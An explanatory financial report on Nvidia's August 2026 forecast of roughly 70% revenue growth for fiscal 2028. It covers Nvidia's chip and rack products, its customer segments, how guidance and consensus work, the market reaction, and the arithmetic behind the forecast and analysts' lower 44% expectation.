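# Nvidia's August 2026 forecast of 70% revenue growth

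## What Nvidia sells and how company forecasts work

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the main supplier of chips for artificial intelligence. It was founded in 1993 and for a long time sold mostly graphics chips for video games. On 26 August 2026, it forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, its accounting year from February 2027 to January 2028.

### Chips, networks and racks

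Nvidia's main product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip with thousands of small computing cores that work at the same time. The CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has far fewer cores, but each is better at working through a long chain of varied instructions. GPUs suit video games because a program can calculate the colours of millions of pixels separately. They also suit neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. A neural network consists of large tables of numbers, called weights, and the computer produces an output by multiplying the input by one table after another. Each multiplication involves a huge number of small calculations that don't depend on each other, so the cores can do them side by side.

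AI companies need this arithmetic for two jobs. In training, they run a network on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights slightly to reduce its errors. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes far less computing than a training run, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA (2026) describes inference as the dominant workload, ahead of training. If that is right, demand for chips now depends less on how many new models the labs plan to build and more on how much people use existing ones.

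Nvidia once shipped mainly individual chips to data centers, but its standard large product is now a complete rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet that works as a single computer. One current design holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers spread them over many, and the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells the links between GPUs as well as the switches, adapters and cables that join racks, which let customers connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Networking brought in more than $31 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia added its own data center CPU, Grace, in 2023. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform the company introduced in 2006, and code written for CUDA is hard to move to a rival's hardware.

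Nvidia designs all these products but relies on other companies for most of the manufacturing. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the chips, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) assemble the systems. Nvidia's revenue forecasts therefore depend partly on how much these suppliers can deliver.

The products come in generations that carry the names of scientists:

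- **Hopper** was the main data center generation in the first years of the AI boom.
- **Blackwell** followed in 2024, and an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, began shipping in mid-2025. Blackwell still made up the vast majority of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.
- **Vera Rubin** pairs a new CPU, Vera, with a new GPU, Rubin. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that the rack version had shipped.

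Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured up to 50 times as much output per megawatt of electricity from a Blackwell Ultra rack as from Hopper, a result that Nvidia cites prominently, and the company expects Rubin to cut the cost of AI output by up to a further ten times. Both figures are maximums, and the biggest gains come on particular kinds of task. But a data center has a fixed supply of power, so an operator who can get several times the output from it has a strong reason to buy the new generation.

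Nvidia acknowledges that the complexity of its yearly product changeovers has delayed production before, and that customers may put off buying a new design. Rubin will have been on the market for only a few months when fiscal 2028 begins, so a good part of the 70% growth presumably depends on that changeover going smoothly.

### Who the customers are

In May 2026, Nvidia went from reporting revenue in five categories, including gaming and cars, to two, Data Center and Edge Computing (NVIDIA, 2026). Edge Computing covers chips for PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and vehicles. Our World in Data (2026) matched eight quarters of old and new figures and confirmed that Edge Computing is a sum of older categories. It brought in $7.2 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Data centers brought in the other $89.0 billion, which Nvidia divides into two lines.

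The larger line, Hyperscale, covers the public clouds and the biggest consumer internet companies. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, and Fortune (2026) gives Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as examples. They build data centers on an enormous scale to run their own services, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon also rent out computing power. They can pay for much of this with profits from their established businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, also compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips.

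ACIE, short for "AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise", covers the remaining data center customers. AI clouds, which the industry calls neoclouds, are companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale whose main business is renting out AI chips. They are much younger than the hyperscalers and rely more on borrowed money. ACIE also includes other companies that build AI systems for their own use, and "sovereign" customers, meaning governments and the national projects they back.

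Nvidia does not report a separate revenue line for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI drive much of the demand for Nvidia's chips, but they often rent the chips from other companies. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, an analyst firm's note on the quarter to April 2026, describes Anthropic as getting Nvidia capacity through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and through CoreWeave. The same model may therefore run on one rack that Nvidia booked under Hyperscale and another that it booked under ACIE. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, and Nvidia counts the chips behind those rentals as ACIE revenue. Because the two lines sort sales by the kind of company that takes the equipment, they are a poor guide to who uses it. A rising ACIE share alone is not evidence that demand has spread beyond the largest technology companies.

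Nvidia can also move customers between the two lines. During the quarter to July 2026 it transferred one company, which it did not name, from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and it restated earlier quarters to match. Nvidia had originally reported almost equal revenue for the two lines in the quarter to April 2026, with $37.9 billion for Hyperscale and $37.4 billion for ACIE. The restated figures are $43.1 billion and $32.2 billion. The transferred company therefore accounted for about $5.2 billion of purchases that quarter, up from roughly $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025.

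### The fiscal calendar and the revenue record

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator. Fiscal 2028 is therefore close to calendar 2027. Quarters end in late April, July, October and January, and the company publishes results three to five weeks later. When it gave the forecast in August 2026, it was one month into the third quarter of fiscal 2027, and fiscal 2028 was more than five months away.

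The revenue figures below come from the year-end releases of NVIDIA (2024), NVIDIA (2025) and NVIDIA (2026).

| Fiscal year | Dates | Revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 January 2022 to 29 January 2023 | $27.0 billion | – |
| 2024 | 30 January 2023 to 28 January 2024 | $60.9 billion | 126% |
| 2025 | 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 114% |
| 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 65% |
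| 2027 | 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027 (53 weeks) | year in progress | |
| 2028 | 1 February 2027 to 30 January 2028 | year not yet begun | |

Revenue grew eightfold in three years. The growth rate fell each year, but the dollars added rose from about $34 billion in fiscal 2024 to $70 billion in fiscal 2025 and $85 billion in fiscal 2026. Fast-growing companies usually follow this pattern because each year's percentage applies to a bigger base. Even at a falling rate, growth can require more factories, memory and electricity than the year before. Data centers supplied $194 billion of fiscal 2026 revenue, about 90% of the total.

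### Guidance

Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results. US law does not require it, and companies differ in how far ahead they forecast. Nvidia has usually forecast one quarter ahead. With each set of results, it publishes expected revenue for the current quarter, plus or minus 2%, along with expected gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold) and operating expenses. Its written outlook in May 2026 gave an expected tax rate for the full year but no full-year revenue figure.

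Those quarterly forecasts have been too low. In November 2025 NVIDIA forecast revenue of $65.0 billion for the quarter then under way and took in $68.1 billion. It forecast $78.0 billion in February 2026 and took in $81.6 billion, then forecast $91.0 billion in May and took in $96.2 billion. Each result was 4% to 6% above the central figure, well outside the stated margin of 2%. Management has a reason to be cautious, since investors punish a missed forecast more than they reward an exact one. People who follow the company therefore treat its quarterly guidance as closer to a minimum.

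Legally, guidance is a "forward-looking statement". US securities law gives a company considerable protection from lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as forward-looking and warned of the risks. Nvidia tells investors not to place "undue reliance" on such statements and accepts no general duty to update them. Guidance rests mostly on the credibility of the people who give it, since it is neither a promise nor a list of signed orders. In August 2026, those people were Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, and Colette Kress, its chief financial officer. Huang stepped down before the next results in November, and Kress is now also interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

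Nvidia must have had year-ahead forecasts internally long before it published one. Some of its products take more than twelve months to manufacture, and it orders from suppliers based on what it expects customers to want, without being able to cancel all of those orders. It had also hinted at its expectations in the letter to shareholders that opens its 2026 annual report, where it wrote of "visibility" into more than $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 through 2027. But that was one total for three calendar years and two product families. An outsider who wanted a figure for 2027 had to subtract what Nvidia had already sold, guess how the remainder would be split between the years, and add revenue from everything else the company sells.

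### Consensus, and why a surprise moves the share price

Analysts at banks and brokerages publish estimates of a company's future revenue and profit for investors. The average of their estimates is called the consensus. Several data firms compile one, and their figures differ slightly because they survey different analysts and drop outdated estimates at different times.

An analyst usually builds an estimate in a spreadsheet, one business line at a time. The analyst can estimate Nvidia's data center revenue from demand by adding up what the hyperscalers and other buyers plan to spend on data centers, then assuming how much of that goes to computing equipment and what share of the equipment spending goes to Nvidia. The analyst can also estimate it from supply by multiplying the number of GPUs that TSMC and the memory makers can support by a price. The two estimates rarely agree, so the analyst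 has to decide which to trust. For the current quarter, analysts rely mostly on company guidance and add a little because Nvidia tends to beat it. For a year that the company has not discussed, they have no guidance and rely on assumptions about when growth will slow. They also have reason to be careful, because a forecast far above everyone else's is embarrassing if it fails.

Investors judge results against analysts' consensus forecast more than against the previous year. In February 2025, for example, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, 78% more than a year earlier. The share price already reflected most of that growth, so investors focused on how the result compared with the $38.3 billion that Wall Street had projected (Fortune, 2025).

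The same logic explains why guidance can matter more than the results it accompanies. In the textbook account, a share is worth the cash that the company will earn for its owners in all future years, with later years counting for less:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is next year's cash, C₂ is the cash of the year after, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. The past quarter matters mainly as a clue to these terms, since it is not in the sum itself. Suppose a company has sales of $100 this year and investors expect $120 next year. If its latest quarter's sales are $26 when they expected $25, they learn of $1 in extra sales. If management forecasts $130 for next year, that is $10 more than they expected. If they then leave their growth rates for later years unchanged, their sales forecasts for every later year also rise by a twelfth.

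Real share prices move less neatly than this because investors may not believe the guidance, or may decide that it only brings forward sales they had expected later. Many will have privately hoped for more than the published consensus, so a forecast that beats it can still disappoint them. Investors can use Nvidia's long record of quarterly guidance to estimate how much to add to its quarterly forecasts. But the August forecast was the company's first for a year ahead (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*), so nobody could know whether the 70% was similarly conservative.

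## What Nvidia announced on 26 August 2026 and how markets responded

On Wednesday 26 August, Nvidia published written results after the New York stock market closed at 4 p.m., then held a conference call for analysts at 5 p.m. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave the 70% forecast on the call. It was not in the press release, and the delay makes it easier to work out which piece of news moved the share price.

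### The written results

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier and 18% more than in the previous quarter. Annual growth had slowed to 65% in fiscal 2026, but Kress told analysts that growth had now sped up for four quarters in a row. Net income was $59.7 billion, including $7.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Nvidia's shares in other companies. Adjusted profit, which excludes such gains, was $54.0 billion, or $2.22 per share.

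For the third quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%. It had never taken in more than $100 billion in a quarter.

The table compares these figures with analysts' estimates reported in *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Nvidia Shares Surge 9% After Forecasting 70% Sales Growth* (Kumar). Where the two articles give different averages, the table shows both.

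| | Nvidia | Analysts' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $96.2 billion | $92.2 billion |
| Second-quarter data center revenue | $89.0 billion | $85.7–85.8 billion |
| Second-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $2.22 | $2.06–2.09 |
| Third-quarter revenue guidance | $108.0 billion | $103.9–105.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 revenue growth (given on the call) | about 70% | 44–45% |

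Nvidia beat every estimate, but investors had come to expect that. The third-quarter guidance was also less surprising than it looks in the table. Gerut reports that professional investors privately expected between $105 billion and $108 billion, known as the "whisper" range, and Nvidia's $108 billion only reached the top of it.

### The wording of the forecast

Kress stated the forecast three times on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). A few sentences into her remarks, she said, "We expect to grow revenue by approximately 70% in fiscal 2028", and described this as a "supply-constrained outlook". She repeated the number when she discussed demand, and called it a "preliminary expectation" in the formal outlook near the end.

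Unlike Nvidia's quarterly guidance, the fiscal 2028 forecast gives no dollar amount or range, only a growth rate over fiscal 2027, which still had five months left. August estimates of the implied fiscal 2028 revenue ran from about $670 billion to $700 billion, depending on the figure assumed for fiscal 2027. Each percentage point of growth is roughly $4 billion, so "approximately" 70% could cover a wide range of revenue. Nvidia also called the forecast "preliminary", meaning it might change, and in November raised it to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

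"Supply-constrained" means that Kress was forecasting how much Nvidia could deliver, and that she thought customers wanted more. She said customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". Several analysts on the call took her to mean that revenue would double, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive, answered them on that basis, although her words literally mean that the growth rate would double. If customers want 100% more and Nvidia can supply 70% more, it will meet about 85% of the demand (1.7 ÷ 2.0). Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

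If both numbers are right, customers could buy quite a bit less than they now plan before Nvidia lost any revenue, but a shortfall from a memory supplier could reduce sales straight away. The 100% figure is the less reliable of the two, though, because it comes from customers' forecasts, not orders, and buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Kress also said that Nvidia's outlook assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China because of "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty". This excludes little compared with current sales. In the second quarter, Nvidia shipped some older Hopper chips to China-based customers under US government licences, and they made up less than 1% of data center revenue. If the US and Chinese governments allowed larger sales, the revenue would be additional to the forecast, provided Nvidia could make the extra chips without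 taking supply from other customers.

### Why Nvidia forecast a full year

Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked in the first question of the call what gave Nvidia the confidence to forecast so far ahead. Huang began with demand, saying that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks in many steps, needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. He also said that about half of Nvidia's business comes from customers other than hyperscalers, and that this half is growing by 100% a year. These are reasons to expect growth, but they don't explain why Nvidia published a figure when it did.

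Huang said customers can no longer just buy chips and install them, because they first have to secure land, electricity and a building, often two or three years ahead. Nvidia now takes part in that planning, working with power companies, site developers and its own suppliers, so it can see earlier which data centers will be ready for equipment. Kress later said Nvidia had already committed to buying much of the parts and manufacturing capacity it would need, which gave it confidence in the growth forecast.

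Huang also wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same information, since all of them were committing large resources. Later in the call he said he was telling analysts exactly what he had told suppliers about next year's needs. Suppliers such as memory makers need to know roughly what Nvidia will order before they expand a factory, so Nvidia must share its plans with many companies. Without a public forecast, those companies would know more than shareholders about Nvidia's next year.

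Nvidia probably had other motives. Gerut's headline presents the forecast as an attempt to silence people who warn of an AI bubble or criticise Nvidia for financing its own customers. Huang did not describe it that way, but Kress spent part of the same call defending those financing deals. A public target may also help persuade suppliers that it is safe to expand, and Huang said he would need the entire supply chain to help if Nvidia was to go beyond 70%.

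Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the bottlenecks. Huang declined to single one out, but he said Nvidia had enough supply for 70% growth and somewhat more. He said suppliers would keep adding capacity through the year and get more usable chips out of existing lines.

### The earlier $1 trillion outlook

On the call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated that 70% growth amounted to about $200 billion more than Nvidia's previous outlook of $1 trillion over three years, and asked which products accounted for the difference.

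Huang gave the $1 trillion figure on 16 March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. He said he expected "at least" that much revenue from Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In 2025 he had given a figure of $500 billion through 2026, which he described as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Sees At Least $1T In Revenue Through 2027*.

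Oreskovic (2026), in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, noticed that both totals in the chart on stage started in 2025. The new $1 trillion total therefore included the earlier $500 billion and added another $500 billion by extending the period to the end of 2027, so expected sales had not doubled in the meantime. Nvidia's managers repeated the $1 trillion figure, with the same limits, on their May results call, according to a summary by the website earningsbeat.

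Rasgon's $200 billion is a rough number because the two outlooks cover different products. The March figure leaves out older Hopper chips and most of what Nvidia sells for PCs and cars, while the August forecast covers the whole company. If analysts' August estimates for the current year are right and revenue then grows 70%, total revenue for fiscal 2026 to 2028 would be around $1.3 trillion. Subtracting the products that the March figure excludes would plausibly leave about $200 billion more than that figure.

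It is harder to tell how far Nvidia's own expectations had risen. Huang based the March figure on the demand and purchase orders he could see then, so it was bound to grow as customers placed more orders for 2027. Some of the $200 billion may just be orders that arrived between March and August. Huang didn't confirm Rasgon's number or break it down by product. He talked about customers beyond the hyperscalers and the rising value of the equipment Nvidia can sell for each data center.

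### The share price from Wednesday to Thursday

Before the results, Nvidia's shares had fallen for seven trading days in a row up to Monday 24 August and had lagged the wider chip sector, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028*. They had also dropped after six of the previous eight quarterly reports, and many options traders were betting on another fall, according to 赵's *大涨超8%，市值飙升4400亿美元！英伟达打破“财报日诅咒”，拯救科技股*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Investors had started to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on chips, and many were uneasy about Nvidia's guarantees for its customers.

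Nvidia's shares closed on Wednesday at $209.66. They slipped a little in after-hours trading when the company published its written results, then jumped after Kress gave the forecast. Axios put the after-hours gain at 4.4% and Gerut at more than 5%, while Vance (2026), in *Nvidia projects $673 billion in sales as AI demand widens*, mentions a high of 5.6%. The figures probably differ because the reporters checked the price at different times. Fewer people trade after hours, so small volumes can move prices a lot.

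The shares kept rising on Thursday. Moadel (2026), in *NVIDIA Surges 6% as a 70% Growth Forecast Overrides a Memory Margin*, reports that they were up about 6% around the 9:30 a.m. opening. The Bull's *Nvidia’s Stock Price Catches A Post Earnings Rally, Floating Nasdaq Boats* (2026) puts them at $229.98 by early afternoon, a gain of 9.7%. They closed at $227.98, up 8.7%. Kumar, drawing on a Bloomberg report, calls it Nvidia's strongest day since April 2025.

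The gain added about $442 billion to Nvidia's market value, which reached roughly $5.5 trillion. The only larger one-day gain by any company was Microsoft's, which was about $450 billion and came less than a month earlier, according to 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)暴涨超8.7%市值增加约4420亿美元 创个股史上第二大单日涨幅* (2026). Nvidia's previous record was about $440 billion, set in April 2025 on the day President Trump paused some of his tariffs. Such records partly reflect how large these companies have become, since an ordinary 1% move in a $5 trillion company is worth $50 billion.

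The effect on the rest of the market was uneven. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 0.7% to 7,730.99, the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite rose 1.6% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.2%, according to The Vindicator's *Tech stocks lead Wall Street* (2026). Most stocks in the S&P 500 fell that day. Technology was the only sector to rise, gaining 3.4%, 赵 reports. Two other chipmakers also rose, with Intel closing 4.4% higher and AMD up slightly in early trading. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, all large buyers of Nvidia's chips, closed lower, but Microsoft and Oracle rose.

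### What moved the shares

The timing is good evidence that something on the call caused the after-hours jump. Investors already had the quarterly results and the $108 billion guidance, and the shares had slipped. The shares rose only after Kress began to speak. The forecast is the most likely cause, since it was the biggest surprise of the evening and she gave it almost at once.

The evidence for the exact size of the effect is weaker, because the after-hours move was the net result of several pieces of news. Kress also announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 8.7% After Hours on Earnings Beat and AWS GPU Deal* (2026) credited the rise to that order and the strong quarter. But Kress said that memory prices would reduce profit margins, which on its own would probably have pushed the shares down.

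Thursday's gain, between a third and a half of the total, is even harder to interpret, because investors had had a night to think and other companies had reported too. Salesforce, which sells business software, rose 22.6% after it credited AI for one of its best quarters ever, and the security company CrowdStrike rose 21%. Their results may have eased the general worry about whether AI pays, and so helped Nvidia a little. They certainly helped the indexes, so Nvidia's forecast doesn't explain the whole rise in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq.

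A rough calculation also suggests that investors did not fully believe the forecast, or had already expected part of it. Growth of 70% instead of 44% means about 18% more revenue in fiscal 2028 (1.70 ÷ 1.44), even with no change to the estimate for fiscal 2027. If investors had raised their revenue expectations for every later year by the same proportion and kept their margin expectations unchanged, the shares should also have risen about 18%. They rose less than half that much. Lower margins explain some of the gap. The rest may be because investors already expected more than the consensus and doubted the forecasts for later years, but the share price doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

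### How analysts reacted

None of the eight analysts who asked questions on the call disputed the 70% forecast. Three asked about the gap between it and the higher demand figure. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global unit that compiles analysts' estimates, told Gerut that the forecast "blew away expectations", particularly because Nvidia does not normally forecast so far ahead. Several Wall Street firms raised their ratings or price targets.

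赵 reports that JPMorgan's analysts thought even 70% might be conservative, because Nvidia had described the forecast as limited by supply while demand was growing much faster. That inference is reasonable and fits the increase in November. But unmet demand adds to sales only if suppliers can produce more or Nvidia raises its prices. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was fairly hopeful about the cost of supply because he thought Nvidia had probably limited the effect of rising memory prices by signing long-term agreements early.

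Skeptics mostly accepted that demand was real but worried about who was paying for it. Dan Hanbury, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Ninety One, said that Nvidia's accounts showed no sign of fake demand, but that the company was financing more and more of its customers' working capital, the money a business needs for day-to-day operations. If he is right, the sales forecast is only partly reassuring, because some of those sales depend on Nvidia's willingness to keep supporting the buyers.

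Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, wrote in a note before the results and forecast came out that Nvidia was raising prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory. He called this dangerous while customers still didn't know what return they would earn on AI. Kress said on the call that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, so some of the 70% will presumably come from charging more for the same equipment. Rasgon assumed this in his question, but Huang did not say in his answer how much of the growth would come from higher prices.

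## What 70% growth means in dollars, and why analysts expected 44%

Nvidia gave a growth rate and no dollar figure, so the forecast has to be multiplied out from revenue in fiscal 2027, the base year:

fiscal 2028 revenue = fiscal 2027 revenue × 1.70

### The base year

In August, fiscal 2027 was about half over. The quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed on the day of the call shows $177.8 billion in first-half revenue. The company expected another $108.0 billion in the third quarter, for a total of $285.8 billion. It had given no forecast for the fourth quarter, which ends in January 2027, so anyone calculating full-year revenue had to estimate that quarter. At 70% growth, each additional $1 billion in the estimate adds $1.7 billion to the forecast for fiscal 2028.

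Before the results, analysts expected revenue of roughly $570 billion in fiscal 2028, which Gerut equates to 44% growth. Dividing $570 billion by 1.44 gives a base of about $396 billion. Growing 70% from that base would bring revenue to about $673 billion, the figure in Vance's headline.

The results made that base too low, because second-quarter revenue was $4 billion above analysts' estimates and third-quarter guidance was about $3 billion above them. Adding both amounts to the base gives about $403 billion. 赵's *2028财年冲刺10000亿美元收入？* reports a similar analysts' estimate for the year, $403.5 billion. For fiscal 2028, Gerut gives a range of $690 billion to $700 billion, and Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* gives "close to $700 billion". At 70% growth, those figures imply a fiscal 2027 base of $406 billion to $412 billion, which would require fourth-quarter revenue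 of $120 billion to $126 billion.

That was a modest assumption. The fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so Nvidia would take in about $116 billion just by keeping up the weekly pace of its third-quarter guidance.

| Assumed fiscal 2027 revenue | Where it comes from | 44% growth | 70% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $396 billion | Estimates before the results | $570 billion | $673 billion | $792 billion |
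| $404 billion | The same, updated for the results and guidance | $581 billion | $686 billion | $807 billion |
| $409 billion | Midpoint of $406–412 billion | $589 billion | $695 billion | $818 billion |
| $424 billion | Third-quarter result and fourth-quarter guidance from November | $610 billion | $720 billion | $847 billion |

The last row uses the $115.8 billion that Nvidia reported for the third quarter and the $130 billion it then forecast for the fourth, as given by EconoTimes. (The raised forecast of 75% would make it about $741 billion.)

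Higher revenue in fiscal 2027 doesn't necessarily mean higher revenue the year after. If a supplier delivers memory in January instead of February, Nvidia may book the sale in fiscal 2027 instead of fiscal 2028, which raises the base and lowers the growth rate that follows. For a company that can sell everything it makes, some of the revenue in a good fourth quarter could be revenue it would otherwise have booked the next year.

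### How much of the surprise was the rate

The $695 billion midpoint for fiscal 2028 revenue is $125 billion above the $570 billion analysts expected. Raising the growth rate from 44% to 70% on the old base accounts for $103 billion of the gap (396 × 0.26). Raising the base from $396 billion to $409 billion accounts for the other $22 billion (13 × 1.70). The higher growth rate explains a little over four-fifths of the gap at the midpoint, 86% if revenue is $690 billion, and 79% if it is $700 billion.

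### A slower rate but a bigger increase

Growth of 70% would still be a slowdown. With the November figures, revenue is on course to grow by about 96% in fiscal 2027, after growing 65% in fiscal 2026. But the increase in dollars would be larger, at about $297 billion in fiscal 2028, compared with $208 billion in fiscal 2027 and $85 billion in fiscal 2026.

Analysts had expected Nvidia to add about $180 billion in revenue in fiscal 2027 and $174 billion in fiscal 2028, so they thought the yearly increase would level off. Nvidia forecast that the increase would instead grow by about half.

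The calendar makes the slowdown look slightly worse than it is. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and fiscal 2028 has 52, so the comparison should be between average weeks:

1.70 × 53/52 ≈ 1.73

Revenue growth per week would slow from about 92% in fiscal 2027 to about 73% the next year. Without adjusting for fiscal 2027's extra week, those figures are 96% and 70%. The same adjustment raises the analysts' 44% to 47%.

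Suppose Nvidia takes in $123 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, which fits the $409 billion base, and its weekly revenue then grows by the same percentage every quarter. Reaching $695 billion would require growth of 17% to 18% a quarter, with revenue of about $218 billion in the quarter to January 2028. The old consensus required only about 11% a quarter, with revenue near $166 billion in that final quarter.

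Revenue had grown by 20% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and 18% in the second, so Nvidia was in effect forecasting that it could keep up its recent pace for another year and a half. But for the third quarter, it guided to slower growth of 12%. For the longer forecast to hold, either growth had to pick up again as more Vera Rubin systems became available, which Kress said she expected from hyperscalers, or the quarterly guidance had to be too low. Revenue actually grew by 20% in the third quarter, which suggests the guidance was too low.

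### What "growth doubling" means

Kress's remark that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year" has at least three possible meanings, and they lead to very different amounts:

- **Revenue doubles.** This is growth of 100%, or about $818 billion on the $409 billion base.
- **The growth rate doubles.** Growth in fiscal 2027 looked like being about 90% in August, so this would mean about 180%, or more than $1.1 trillion.
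- **The yearly increase in dollars doubles.** Nvidia was on course to add about $193 billion in fiscal 2027. Twice that would be $386 billion, or growth of 94%.

She almost certainly meant that revenue would double, because analysts on the call and Huang, in his answers, understood her that way. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) was less clear. It wrote that the growth outlook would be "closer to double" based on customers' forecasts, which a reader could easily take to mean double the 70% rate, or 140%.

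Analysts expected revenue of about $570 billion, Nvidia thought it could deliver about $695 billion, and, on this reading, customers' plans added up to about $818 billion. Customers therefore wanted about $123 billion more than Nvidia thought it could supply, which is coincidentally close to the gap of about $125 billion between Nvidia's forecast and the analysts'.

### Where the 44% came from

Some reports compare the forecast with 44% and others with 45% because they use different data firms. *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) takes the 44% from Visible Alpha, and 赵 takes about 45% from FactSet. *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth next year*, a Reuters report by Rooprai, Cherney and Sophia, gives 44% without naming a data firm.

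The difference, 0.7% of expected revenue, is too small to matter, and rounding alone could explain it if the averages were, say, 44.4% and 44.6%. Average revenue estimates for the third quarter, which was already under way, differed by more: $104.2 billion from LSEG, about $105 billion from FactSet and $105.4 billion from Visible Alpha.

Behind the averages, analysts also disagreed widely about individual products. Two days before the call, Otto (2026), in *Nvidia earnings preview*, put the Visible Alpha consensus for data center revenue in fiscal 2027 at $368.8 billion. Analysts expected $135.7 billion of that to come from Blackwell, whose revenue would then fall by 71% in fiscal 2028 as Rubin replaced it. But their estimates of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that had just ended ranged from $6.3 billion to $76.3 billion. Only 11 sources gave a Blackwell figure, against 30 for data centers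 as a whole, and Otto suspects that some analysts don't separate it out. The total is therefore much more reliable than its parts, and the consensus is a poor guide to how fast analysts thought Rubin would sell.

For fiscal 2029, 赵 reports a FactSet consensus of just under $750 billion, or growth of a little over 30%. Analysts therefore expected growth to fall from about 83% to 44% to roughly 30% over three years. Nvidia's forecast put fiscal 2028 revenue within about $55 billion of what analysts had expected for fiscal 2029.

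### Why the estimates were low

Analysts' forecasts were also too low the year before. In August 2025, according to Barchart, they expected revenue of $202.4 billion in fiscal 2026 and $259.4 billion in fiscal 2027, which is growth of only 28%, compared with the 44% they expected this time. Fiscal 2027 revenue is now expected to be about $424 billion, 63% more than they forecast.

Analysts raised their estimates in steps as Nvidia reported each quarter. The Visible Alpha consensus for data center revenue in fiscal 2027 was $252.4 billion in August 2025 and $264.9 billion that October, according to S&P Global (2025). It was $311.0 billion in February 2026, according to Otto, and reached the $368.8 billion mentioned above in August. Analysts apparently did not assume that the next few quarters would bring similar surprises.

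One likely reason is anchoring, the habit of starting from a known number and adjusting it too little. The quarterly estimates are good evidence of this. *NVIDIA Earnings* (2026), a page from REX Shares, which sells funds tied to Nvidia's share price, counts 14 straight quarters in which revenue beat the middle of Nvidia's guidance, by 8.1% on average. In the last six, revenue beat it by 2.5% to 5.7%. Yet analysts' consensus was only 1.2% above guidance for the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and 0.7% above for the third. Otto shows much the same for the first quarter, when analysts expected $78.5 billion against guidance of $78.0 billion.

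Nvidia had issued no guidance for fiscal 2028, but analysts had Huang's figure of at least $1 trillion through 2027. The old consensus for fiscal 2027 and 2028, plus actual revenue for fiscal 2026, adds up to about $1.18 trillion. Subtracting perhaps $100 billion for products that Huang's figure excluded leaves roughly $1.08 trillion, less than 10% above his minimum. The calculation is rough, and analysts may have reached their estimates independently, but this looks a lot like the same habit of staying close to the company's own figures.

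Doubts about customers' spending probably mattered as much. Morningstar thinks the market assumed that the largest hyperscalers would spend $1.0 trillion in 2027, or perhaps less. Kress put the figure for the top five at $1.3 trillion, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026. On those figures, the market expected their spending to rise about 25%, while Kress expected more than 60%. An analyst who estimated Nvidia's revenue from its customers' budgets would get a much lower number using the market's assumption.

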